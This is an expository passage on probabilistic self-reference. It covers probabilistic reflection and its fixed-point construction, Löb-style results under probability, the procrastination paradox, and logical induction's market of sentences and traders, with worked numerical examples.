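Finally, a long-run proportion is not obviously a degree of belief. It records how a sentence behaves under repeated revision, and Cieśliński and colleagues distinguish this semantic kind of probability from the subjective kind that RKf describes. Long-run proportions alone can't model the agent with the urn, because its credence of 1/2 in blue comes from what it knows about the balls. Campbell-Moore therefore also studies revisions in which each new probability comes from the weights on possible worlds. These can represent the urn, but they no longer average out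 the behaviour of π. With a single world, the probability of π switches between 0 and 1 at every stage instead of converging.

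## Can a probability function stand in for truth in its own language?

Campbell-Moore's staged construction leaves the probability of a paradoxical sentence unsettled. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász instead gave every sentence one exact probability and limited how precisely an agent must know its own credences. They described the idea in a 2013 draft paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. The idea came out of a week-long workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they had shown that a series of earlier versions could not work. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Christiano and co-authors accept that an expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but argue that it can contain its own probability function.

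### Probabilistic reflection

Let P be the agent's credence function as we describe it in the metalanguage, so P(φ) is a number. As before, Pr is the symbol for this function in the object language. The agent has a consistent background theory, such as PA, whose axioms do not mention Pr.

*Probabilistic reflection* is the requirement that, for every sentence φ, including those that contain Pr, and all rational numbers a and b,

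if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

For example, an agent with credence 0.62 in φ must be certain that its credence lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also between 0.6199 and 0.6201, but it need not be certain that its credence is exactly 0.62. The bounds a and b can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the interval from 0.99 to 2 covers a credence of 1.

A slightly weaker principle follows in the other direction. Suppose P(φ) is below a. Then the agent is certain that Pr(φ) < a, so it gives no probability to Pr(φ) being a or more. The same reasoning works above b, and therefore:

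if P(a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), illustrates the principle with a probabilistic version of the liar paradox, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." This statement, W, is equivalent to Pr(W) < 0.3.

- If P(W) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that Pr(W) < 0.3. It would then be certain of W, so P(W) would be 1.
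- If P(W) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that Pr(W) > 0.3. It would then be certain that W is false, so P(W) would be 0.

So P(W) must be exactly 0.3. The agent is certain that its credence in W lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it does not know whether that credence is below 0.3. Its credence that Pr(W) is slightly below 0.3 is the same as its credence in W, which is 0.3. It assigns the other 0.7 to Pr(W) being 0.3 or slightly more.

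### Why the principle has strict inequalities and one direction

If we replaced each < with ≤, an agent with credence 0.3 in W would have to be certain that Pr(W) is exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that W is false, so its credence in W would have to be 0, not 0.3. Since we have already ruled out every other value, no value would be possible for the agent's credence in W.

Making the principle run both ways also fails. The two-way version adds that if the agent is certain that a < Pr(φ) < b, then a < P(φ) < b. The probabilistic liar with a threshold of 1, which was λ in the arguments about RKf, shows why. Call it G here:

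G ↔ Pr(G) < 1.

Suppose P(G) < 1. By reflection, the agent is certain that Pr(G) < 1. Since G is equivalent to Pr(G) < 1, the agent is also certain of G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction. Therefore P(G) = 1, and the agent is again certain that Pr(G) < 1. If reflection also held in the converse direction, this certainty would imply P(G) < 1, which is false. The one-way principle avoids the contradiction by allowing the agent to be wrong about Pr(G).

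### Finding a function that describes itself

The argument about W shows what a function satisfying the principle must be like, but not that one exists. Christiano and co-authors prove that such a function exists by treating it as a fixed point.

1. Let the candidates be all the coherent credence functions for the extended language that give probability 1 to the background theory. They do not have to describe themselves correctly. There are some candidates, because we can take any model of the theory, give Pr any meaning we like, and assign 1 to the sentences that come out true and 0 to the others.
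2. The set of candidates is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two candidates is another candidate. It is also *compact*, which here means that any infinite sequence of candidates contains a subsequence that converges, sentence by sentence, to a candidate.
3. For each candidate P, let f(P) be the set of candidates that describe P correctly. A candidate Q belongs to f(P) if Q(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1 whenever a < P(φ) < b. This set is never empty, since we can choose a model in which Pr has the values of P. It is also convex, because an average of two functions that are certain of something is certain of it too.
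4. P satisfies probabilistic reflection exactly when P belongs to f(P). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in its version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that some P does, as long as f has a *closed graph*.

A closed graph means that correct descriptions stay correct in the limit. Suppose candidates P₁, P₂, P₃, … converge to P, and the functions Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, … that correctly describe them converge to Q. We need to show that Q correctly describes P. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large enough n, so those Qₙ give probability 1 to "a < Pr(φ) < b", and so does Q. This step needs strict inequalities. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.3 + 1/n, then P(φ) is at most 0.3 but none of the Pₙ(φ) are, so the Qₙ need not give probability 1 to "Pr(φ) ≤ 0.3".

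The fixed point can be shown on a graph for W alone. If P(W) is 0.2, every function that describes P correctly gives W probability 1. If P(W) is 0.4, every such function gives W probability 0. If P(W) is 0.3, a correct description only requires Pr(W) to be extremely close to 0.3. This leaves W open, so the describing functions can give it any probability from 0 to 1. The graph of f is therefore a horizontal line at height 1 until 0.3, where it drops vertically to 0 and stays there. The diagonal, where a function and its description agree, crosses the vertical part at height 0.3, and this crossing is the fixed point. If the description had to be exact, only the bottom of the vertical part would remain, so the diagonal would not meet the graph and there would be no fixed point.

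### A credence just below 1

The agent's beliefs about G are stranger than its beliefs about W. It is certain that Pr(G) < 1. Its actual credence in G is 1, so by reflection it is also certain that Pr(G) > 0.9, Pr(G) > 0.99, Pr(G) > 0.999, and so on. No real number satisfies all of these conditions.

Any finite number of the conditions are true of some number slightly below 1, so by the compactness theorem, the whole infinite list holds in some model. In that model, 1 − Pr(G) is *infinitesimal*, meaning positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n. Its reciprocal is larger than every ordinary number, so the model must be nonstandard.

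*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent function that satisfies probabilistic reflection over a theory extending PA puts all its weight on nonstandard worlds. The proof uses *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases, listed one after another, add up to the probability that one of them holds. The worlds where Pr(G) is at most 0.9 have total weight 0, and so do those where it is at most 0.99, and so on. Infinitely many zeros add up to 0, so the worlds where Pr(G) is at or below at least one of these bounds have total weight 0. These include every standard world where G is true, and the worlds where G is false already have weight 0.

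The agent can still be right about all of ordinary arithmetic. The theorem applies to any consistent background theory that extends PA, including the set of all true arithmetical sentences. Some nonstandard models agree with the ordinary numbers on all of these sentences and differ only on sentences that mention Pr.

However, the agent's credences violate the Gaifman condition. With the usual facts about fractions in its background theory, the agent is certain that Pr(G) < 1 − 1/n for some n, but it gives probability 0 to this inequality for each ordinary n. RKσ's omega-inconsistency has the same pattern.

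A modeller can use only standard worlds by giving up countable additivity. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* constructs weights on standard worlds that satisfy reflection and add up correctly for any finite number of cases. The weights behave like a lottery over the natural numbers in which every ticket has probability 0 but some ticket is certain to win. In each world where G is true, Pr(G) is an ordinary real number below 1, but for any n, the worlds where Pr(G) is below 1 − 1/n together have weight 0.

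Each sentence has the same probability under both sets of weights, so the agent's credences don't determine whether its worlds are nonstandard with countable additivity or standard without it. The modeler makes that choice in the metalanguage.

### Whether the agent can know that the principle holds

An agent that satisfies probabilistic reflection cannot be certain that it does. We can write the principle in the object language by replacing P with Pr. Applied to G, it becomes "if Pr(G) < 1, then Pr(Pr(G) < 1) = 1".

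Suppose the agent is certain of this and certain that provably equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. Since it is certain that Pr(G) < 1, it is certain that "Pr(G) < 1" has probability 1. The quoted sentence is equivalent to G, so the agent is certain that Pr(G) = 1. But it is also certain that Pr(G) < 1, so its credences are incoherent.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's announcement, Christiano explains that the general principle is true of P but has probability 0. The agent is certain of each particular consequence, such as "0.61 < Pr(φ) < 0.63" for a sentence in which its credence is 0.62. It denies the general principle because the principle fails for Pr in all the worlds the agent considers possible. An introspection principle for certainty could likewise be true of an agent that is not certain of it, as Cieśliński and colleagues observed of RKf. Christiano and his co-authors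 did not know whether some weaker reflection principle could be true of the agent, certain for it, and still useful.

### The dispute over Tarski's theorem

Tarski's theorem still applies to the language with Pr, so no formula in that language defines truth for all its sentences. The question is how far Pr can substitute for a truth predicate.

For sentences of ordinary arithmetic, a probability function can fully stand in for truth. Suppose the background theory contains every true arithmetical sentence. If φ is a true arithmetical sentence, the agent is certain of φ and certain that Pr(φ) > 1/2. If φ is a false one, the agent is certain that both claims are false. Either way, it is certain that Pr(φ) > 1/2 if and only if φ, which is what Tarski required of a truth definition. But the agent has credence 0.3 in W and is certain that Pr(W) is below 1/2, so its credence in the corresponding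 claim for W is only 0.7.

Probability 1 does not guarantee truth either. If we interpret Pr as the agent's real credence function, G is false, since the agent's credence in it is 1. Stuart Armstrong raised this in the discussion and asked whether it might make the system inconsistent. It doesn't, because the fixed-point proof gives a coherent function that assigns probability 1 to all the required sentences, and no coherent function assigns probability 1 to a contradiction. Christiano answered that the function can be wrong about its own values by an infinitesimal, so we should not expect it to handle exact claims well.

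Abram Demski doubted that a one-way principle is very informative. He compared it to theories of truth that keep only half of Tarski's equivalence. "Glut" theories keep the step from A to "A is true", and so may count too many sentences as true, while "gap" theories keep the reverse step and may count too few. Probabilistic reflection looked to him like a glut theory, and he asked whether an agent could satisfy it trivially by being certain of every claim about its credences.

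Christiano replied that coherence prevents this, because an agent can't be certain both that Pr(φ) < 0.4 and that Pr(φ) > 0.4. He also pointed to the weaker principle in the other direction, under which the agent's certainties about its credences are correct except possibly at the endpoints. Demski accepted that the glut was only infinitesimal. Christiano's reply is convincing for most sentences, since an agent rarely needs to know its credence to infinitely many digits.

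Another commenter suspected that the proof uses a metalanguage without saying so, because it does not show that the original language, without Pr, can define P. Mercier and colleagues have coherent functions that arithmetic can define, but those functions cannot satisfy probabilistic reflection, because they put positive weight on single completions and a self-referring sentence can split any such weight. Suppose P(S) = 0.6, and let S′ be equivalent to "S, and Pr(S′) < 0.3". Under reflection, if P(S′) were below 0.3, S′ would have the same probability as S, 0.6. If P(S′) were above 0.3, S′ would have probability 0. Both are contradictions, so P(S′) is 0.3, half the weight of S. We can repeat this split indefinitely, so no single completion can have positive weight under reflection.

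The proof also gives no method for calculating P, and no program could calculate it exactly, since no coherent function over PA is computable. More than one function satisfies the principle. Maurmann's *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) considers "truth-teller" sentences, such as a sentence H equivalent to Pr(H) > 1/2. Under reflection, H can only have probability 0, 1/2 or 1. Both 0 and 1 are possible, because the fixed-point proof still works when restricted to candidates that give H probability 0, or to those that give it 1.

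This freedom can affect decisions. In an example from the discussion, K is equivalent to Pr(K) < 0.1, so P(K) = 0.1. Option A yields 10 if K is false and nothing if K is true, while option B always yields 5. A's expected value is 9, but an agent certain it will choose B may still do so. In its worlds, the probability of choosing A can be infinitesimal, and reflection does not constrain the ratio of two infinitesimals. The agent can therefore believe that K would probably be true if it chose A, which makes A look worse than B.

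### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proofs from trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Christiano hoped that using probabilities would make this trust possible. Yudkowsky cautioned that the result did not yet achieve this. That would still require a version that a computer could run and a worked account of an agent modifying itself.

Löb's theorem fails for probabilities. A probabilistic version would say that if an agent is certain of "if Pr(A) > 0.9, then A", it must be certain of A. Let A be 0 = 1. The agent's credence in A is 0, so by reflection it is certain that Pr(A) < 0.9. It is therefore certain that the implication's condition is false, which makes it certain of the implication, but it still does not believe that 0 = 1. PA cannot prove the corresponding implication, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because it cannot prove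 that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails in two places when probability replaces provability. The proof combines a proof of "if A, then B" with a proof of A to get a proof of B. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* explains that credences above 0.9 in both "if A, then B" and A guarantee only a credence above 0.8 in B. Maurmann found that the proof fails even when we avoid this loss of credence. Let S be "Santa Claus exists", and let L be equivalent to "if Pr(L) > 0, then Pr(S) = 1".

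1. Suppose P(L) > 0. By reflection, the agent is certain that Pr(L) > 0.
2. L and Pr(L) > 0 together imply Pr(S) = 1, so the agent gives Pr(S) = 1 a positive probability.
3. By the weaker principle in the other direction, P(S) = 1.

We have shown that if P(L) > 0, then P(S) = 1, so L is true of the agent. At this point in Löb's proof, the theory would prove L and then derive S. The agent cannot take the same step, because L is equivalent to "Pr(L) = 0 or Pr(S) = 1" and reflection never makes the agent certain of exact values. An agent that doubts S therefore has credence 0 in L, even though L is true of it. Changing the thresholds does not help, because the first step needs a strict inequality where the last needs a non-strict one.

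Losing Löb's theorem has a cost, since programs can use it to prove that they will cooperate with each other. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* offers a replacement. Write B(x) for "Pr(x) > c", where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The lemma says that if a theory proves B(B(x) → x) → x, it proves x. For example, let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose the members all cooperate whenever the group's shared credence in "if we believe we will cooperate, we will" is above c. The proof is short:

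1. x implies "B(x) → x", so the second is at least as probable as the first. Therefore B(x) implies B(B(x) → x).
2. By assumption, B(B(x) → x) implies x. So B(x) implies x.
3. Since the theory has proved "B(x) → x", that sentence has probability 1, and B(B(x) → x) holds.
4. By the assumption again, x holds.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma* leaves open whether its axioms are consistent with the ordinary laws of probability. They are, because RKf is consistent and proves both the axioms and the laws.

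An agent still needs a positive reason to trust its successor. If they share a credence function, the agent can be certain of the successor's approximate credence in any particular sentence, but it gives probability 0 to the general claim that the successor satisfies reflection.

Trust can also go wrong over an endless series of successors. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. If each theory in an infinite series of theories extending PA proves that the next one is sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. For example, there could be one agent for each day, all of whom want somebody to press a button eventually. Each agent is certain that the next will make sure this happens, so it leaves the button alone, and nobody ever presses it. In a nonstandard model, their belief that someone will press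 the button can be true because the button is pressed on a day whose number is larger than every ordinary number. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Christiano's logic has the same problem.

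## How does logical induction assign probabilities before there is a proof?

The credence function of Christiano and co-authors is coherent, so it gives any claim about a digit of pi a probability of 0 or 1, and no program can compute it. *Logical induction*, proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues, instead uses a program that can be run. Each day, the program outputs new credences based on a finite list of theorems, and on any given day these credences may be incoherent. The one requirement is that, over the long run, no betting strategy that a fast program can carry out earns unlimited money from the credences while risking only a limited amount.

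### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats credences as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, anyone can buy or sell shares in φ at the price Pₙ(φ), a rational number from 0 to 1. A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare a market to a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner fills in one column a day, which separates what it already knows from what it could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but with fourteen ones they have to count before the answer is in their column.

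The reasoner receives theorems from a *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite lists D₁, D₂, D₃, ..., each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to assign sensible probabilities to sentences that are not yet on the list.

A world is *plausible* on day n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. New theorems gradually rule out worlds. For example, if "A or B" is added to the list, worlds where A and B are both false stop being plausible, but A may still be true in some plausible worlds and false in others.

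### Traders that respond smoothly to prices

A *trader* is a program that produces orders for shares each day. Its orders can depend on all the prices up to and including that day's. We can write the order for day n as

Tₙ = ξ₁ × (φ₁ − p₁) + … + ξₖ × (φₖ − pₖ),

where pᵢ is the day's price for φᵢ, and ξᵢ is the number of shares the trader buys (or sells, if ξᵢ is negative). To find the profit in a particular world, we replace each φᵢ with 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false.

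In one example, a trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.90, sells three shares in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at $0.05 and sells one share in Goldbach's conjecture at $0.98. It pays $2.47 overall. Once "1 + 1 = 2" is on the list of theorems, the four shares are worth $4 and the three it sold are worth nothing. The trader's profit is then $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false, or $0.53 if it is true, because the trader would owe $1 on the share it sold. Both outcomes remain plausible until the deductive process settles the conjecture.

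The number of shares a trader orders must be a continuous function of the prices, so a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in the order. This rules out a trader that buys one share when the price is below $0.50 and sells one otherwise. That trader would trade at every price, and for some sentences about the market's own prices it would win whatever the price was. A trader that buys 10 × (0.50 − p) shares at price p is allowed. It buys half a share at $0.45, sells half a share at $0.55 and does nothing at $0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the rule as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices.

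Traders must also be *efficient*, meaning that they run in polynomial time. The time a trader takes to produce its orders for day n can grow only as fast as some fixed power of n, such as n³. This choice is partly for convenience, and a stricter limit on the traders would allow faster but less capable reasoners.

### Limited losses and unlimited gains

A trader *exploits* a market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. We measure these losses and gains by the value of the trader's holdings on every day n, in every world that is plausible on day n.

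The limit on losses affects even a trader whose bets are all correct. Suppose an efficient program lists the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, and so on, but the proof of φₙ appears only on day 2ⁿ, and the theorems proved before then do not settle φₙ. Suppose also that the market prices φₙ at $0.40 on day n.

One trader buys a share in φₙ every day. By day 100 it has spent $40, and proofs have appeared for only the first six sentences. In the worst plausible world, all the others are false, so the trader has lost $34. By day 1,000 its worst plausible loss is $391. This loss keeps growing, so the trader does not exploit the market, although every bet will eventually pay.

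A more patient trader buys one share, waits for the proof, and only then buys a share in the sentence for the current day.

| Day | Share bought at $0.40 | Day the proof appears | Profit from earlier bets | Lowest plausible worth after buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st sentence | 2 | $0 | −$0.40 |
| 2 | 2nd sentence | 4 | $0.60 | $0.20 |
| 4 | 4th sentence | 16 | $1.20 | $0.80 |
| 16 | 16th sentence | 65,536 | $1.80 | $1.40 |
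| 65,536 | 65,536th sentence | 2 to the power 65,536 | $2.40 | $2.00 |

This trader never risks more than $0.40, and its profits grow without limit, so it exploits the market. It needs an enormous amount of time to make even $3, but the definition of exploitation has no deadline. A trader willing to risk $10 could keep 25 bets open at once and profit sooner.

A trader can also profit from sentences that never get a proof. Assuming PA is consistent, it settles neither Con(PA) nor its negation. Suppose a trader pays $5 for ten shares in Con(PA) at $0.20 and ten in ¬Con(PA) at $0.30. In every plausible world exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader's shares are worth $10 in total. If the market kept those prices, the trader could make the same $5 profit every day.

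A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes this result as a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea in economics that prices already reflect the available information.

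The logical induction criterion relaxes the Dutch book argument's assumption of logical omniscience. Losing 90 cents to de Finetti's bookie no longer makes an agent irrational by itself. The agent's credences fail the criterion only if a fast program could keep winning such bets forever without risking more than a fixed amount.

### Building prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues build their logical inductor by finding prices at which a given trader has nothing to gain by trading, and then combining all the traders into one "supertrader".

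Suppose a trader has orders for k sentences. A list of k prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube. A rule then adjusts these prices, raising the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowering the price of each it would sell by the number of shares, but stopping at 1 or 0. This rule maps the cube to itself and is continuous because the orders are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves at least one point unchanged.

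At the fixed point, the trader buys shares in a sentence only at $1 and sells them only at $0. Neither trade can make a profit, because a share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0. For the trader that buys 10 × (0.50 − p) shares, the fixed point is $0.50.

The prices at the fixed point may be irrational, and a program can't write those down, so it searches lists of rational prices until it finds one at which day n's orders can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Continuity guarantees that such lists exist near the fixed point. The program can check each list because the orders involve finitely many sentences, and so finitely many combinations of true and false. Over all days, the trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

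We can list every efficient trader by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and canceling a program's orders whenever it exceeds its limit. The limits are needed because no program can determine, for every other program, whether it runs in polynomial time. Trader number k joins the market on day k, so the logical induction algorithm only has to handle finitely many traders each day.

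If we added up all the traders' orders, one trader could win a fortune while another lost the same amount, and their combined profit would still be below $1. We therefore replace each trader with copies that have budgets of $1, $2, $3, and so on. Each copy places the same orders as the original, but scales them down if they could push its total loss in some plausible world over its budget. If the original never risks as much as $5, its $5 copy places the same orders without scaling them down.

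The supertrader gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so it can lose at most the sum of b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ over all k and b, which is $2. On any day, all copies of a trader with large enough budgets place the same orders, so a program can add up the infinitely many copies exactly. Each day, the program finds prices for the supertrader using the method for a single trader.

Suppose trader 3 never risks as much as $5. Its $5 copy has a weight of 1/256, so if trader 3 were ever worth $768 in some plausible world, this copy would contribute $3 to the supertrader. The other copies together lose less than $2, so the supertrader would have gained more than $1, which the prices make impossible. Trader 3's gains therefore stay below $768. The same reasoning limits the gains of every efficient trader whose losses are limited.

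### Why the traders need less time than the market

The supertrader runs all the traders' programs, so the market uses more computing time than any of them. Two results in Svozil's *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) help show why it must, though the paper does not discuss logical induction.

One result is that for every trader that is a computer program with exact orders, there is a computable sequence of prices on which it never makes a profit. The price moves against whatever the trader holds. For example, suppose the price starts at 100 and moves by 10% each day, and the trader holds one share for a day, bets against one share the next day and then stops. The price falls to 90 on the first day, so the trader loses 10, and rises to 99 on the second, so it loses 9.

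Svozil's construction has little bearing on the logical induction criterion. He builds a different sequence of prices for each trader, while a logical inductor has to resist every efficient trader with a single sequence. His prices can also move freely, and he notes that a price that never changes prevents everyone from making a profit. A logical inductor cannot use that method because theorems determine what its shares pay, and it would lose money if it kept selling shares in proved theorems at $0.40.

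If a program generates a sequence of prices that changes at every step, another program can calculate each change in advance and profit from it. We can adapt this idea to a market in sentences. Let Sₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below $0.50. The market is a program, so the diagonal lemma provides such a sentence for each n. Running the program determines the price, so PA can prove or refute Sₙ.

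A trader with unlimited time can run the market's program before placing its order. If the price of Sₙ is below $0.50, Sₙ is true and the trader buys. Otherwise Sₙ is false and the trader sells. It makes at least $0.50 on each bet, and because it waits for a proof to settle one bet before placing the next, it never risks more than $0.50. It also obeys the continuity rule, because it works out the number of shares beforehand, so its order does not react to the price. Every computable market can therefore be exploited by some computable trader.

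The argument also shows that every logical inductor needs more than polynomial time to calculate the price of Sₙ. If a market's program could calculate that price in polynomial time, an efficient trader could run the program and exploit the market.

Svozil also describes how the theory of randomness uses the same test. A sequence of coin tosses is *computably random* if no program can make unlimited gains with limited losses by betting on it at fair odds. Logical induction uses the test to evaluate prices against fixed mathematical truths, rather than to evaluate a sequence's randomness against fixed odds.

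### What the prices settle down to

The price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of φ kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60. A trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price, making more than $0.20 each time and never risking more than $0.40. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so each price must approach a limit, P∞(φ). In the full proof, the trader phases in its orders over a small range of prices to satisfy the continuity rule.

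The limiting prices are coherent. If PA proved φ but the price of φ stayed near $0.90, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, making a certain profit of about $0.10 on each. If PA proved that φ and ψ exclude each other but the price of "φ or ψ" did not approach the sum of their prices, a trader could buy whichever side was cheaper and sell the other. The limiting prices therefore correspond to weights on the completions of PA.

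If PA does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) is below 1, and if PA does not disprove φ, then P∞(φ) is above 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property *non-dogmatism*. Suppose the price of φ fell towards 0 without a disproof. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below $0.50, another below $0.25, another below $0.125, and so on, without ever spending more than $1 in total. But φ would still be true in some plausible world, where each share would be worth $1, so the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

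If PA does not disprove φ, the limiting price of φ is at least C/2ᵏ, where k is roughly the length of the shortest program that outputs φ and C is a positive constant for that logical inductor. This lower bound is higher for simpler sentences. Consistent infinite theories also get a positive limiting probability. For example, a logical inductor that starts with pure logic gives one to the infinitely many axioms of set theory all holding together, provided that they are consistent, so it can later adopt them by conditioning. If it instead gave each axiom an independent probability of one half, the probability that they all hold would be 0.

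Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ produces a logical inductor for PA with ψ as an extra axiom, even though the prices on a given day may be inconsistent with each other. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "φ and ψ" has a price of 0.12 but ψ has a price of only 0.01. The usual formula would then give φ a conditional probability of 1,200%, so their definition caps it at 100%.

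The same method lets an agent learn about the world. We can add symbols to the language that PA proves nothing about, such as b₁ for "the first observation is a 1". The limiting probabilities for these symbols predict observations at least as well, up to a constant factor, as Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor. This is an idealised method that uses every computable pattern and gives simpler ones more weight.

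### How this fits the limits on computability

No program can compute a coherent credence function over PA. Logical induction computes prices for sentences each day, but these prices are generally incoherent. In the version that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, all but finitely many sentences have a price of 0 on any given day, so there are always sentences φ for which both φ and ¬φ have a price of 0, even though the two prices should add up to 1. The limiting prices are coherent but only limit-computable, and the program's calculations don't show how close its current prices are to them.

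The limiting prices also differ from the truth. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is true, but PA does not prove it, so its limiting price is below 1. The limiting price of ¬Con(PA) is therefore above 0. This violates the Gaifman condition and means that some of the weight remains on completions that contain false sentences.

A logical inductor learns to expect no contradiction in PA proofs up to any given finite length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. A program that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction could do this too, but it would also treat an inconsistent theory as consistent until then. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, one for each day, a logical inductor's price on day n for "theory n is inconsistent" approaches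 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by day n.

### Believing theorems before their proofs appear

A logical inductor has to give some theorems substantial credence before it finds their proofs, because otherwise a trader could profit from noticing which sentences will get proofs. This requires more than credences in theorems that approach 1. A simple program can achieve that by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when it finds a proof.

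Suppose an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, and so on. Then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1:

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this *provability induction*. It holds because the patient trader could make unlimited profits if the price of φₙ on day n kept returning to $0.40, or to any price a fixed distance below $1. The program only has to write the sentences down quickly, and their proofs can be any length.

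Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this for all inputs at once. For each n, PA can prove "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program. These sentences are easy to list, so a logical inductor eventually becomes confident of the nth one by day n, perhaps millions of days before anyone could finish the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who started trusting Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones.

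The choice of the nth sentence on the nth day is arbitrary. If a program can list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … efficiently, it can also list every second sentence, or sentence number n² for each n, so the logical inductor also learns the theorems at those faster rates. But the result concerns a whole sequence, and for a single theorem it guarantees only that the price will eventually approach 1.

A logical inductor also learns how sentences relate to each other before it knows which of them are true. The slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the sum of the day-n prices of the three possible outputs for input n approaches $1 as n grows. If the sum repeatedly went above $1.10, a trader could each time sell one share in each claim, wait for the calculation, pay $1 for the true claim and keep more than $0.10. An agent that gave 100% credence to two different outputs for the same input, and did so for one input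 after another, would therefore violate the logical induction criterion.

More generally, a logical inductor learns to assign probabilities that approximately satisfy any linear relation between the truth values of sentences, as long as an efficient program can list the sentences and the relation. Suppose there are seven sentences for each day and exactly three are true, but finding out which three takes a very long calculation. The probabilities for that day's seven sentences will add up to nearly 3. As the logical inductor learns more, it may raise some of these probabilities and lower others, but their total will stay close to 3.

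### Frequencies in sequences that look random

In some sequences of sentences, the only pattern an efficient trader could find is how often the sentences are true. Let φₙ be the sentence that the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Writing φₙ down is easy, but even for small n, nobody could calculate the digit. A sensible price for φₙ on day n is about $0.10.

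To state the result exactly, we need to say what it means for a sequence to look random to efficient traders. A *weighting* gives each φᵢ a weight wᵢ from 0 to 1, with the total weight growing without limit. An efficient program must produce the weights, which can depend continuously on the prices so far. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if PA disproves it. A sequence of sentences that PA can decide is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

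(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

Consider a sequence of sentences that are true with frequency p, where no efficient method can pick out a part of the sequence with a higher or lower frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every such sequence, Pₙ(φₙ) → p, where Pₙ(φₙ) is the probability, or price, that the logical inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n. For example, if each sentence says that a different digit of pi is 7, the price approaches 10% for digits the logical inductor hasn't yet calculated. If the prices stayed near $0.05, a trader that bought shares paying $1 for each true sentence would make about $0.05 per share on average. Each sentence's price eventually moves from 10% to 0 or 1 as the logical inductor calculates that digit.

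The result depends on the assumption that these digits are pseudorandom, and it applies to large n. A logical inductor, unlike Eisenstat's construction, guarantees credences of this kind in the long run, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible credence for the 87,653rd digit on any particular day.

Among the sentences a good reasoner prices at 50%, the fraction that are true need not be close to half. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, and so on. All the sentences in a group are true if a certain distant digit of pi is even, and false if it is odd, with a different digit for each group. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should price every sentence at 50%. But if the group of a million sentences is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true. If the next group, of ten million, is false, this falls to at most 10%.

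The frequency of true sentences in this sequence may never converge, so the sequence may not be pseudorandom under the definition above. A stronger theorem covers it by using only weightings that put a limited amount of weight on sentences before their answers become available. The patient trader had the same restriction, since it could not keep buying shares while its earlier bets were open. If the digits are unpredictable relative to these weightings, the prices still approach $0.50.

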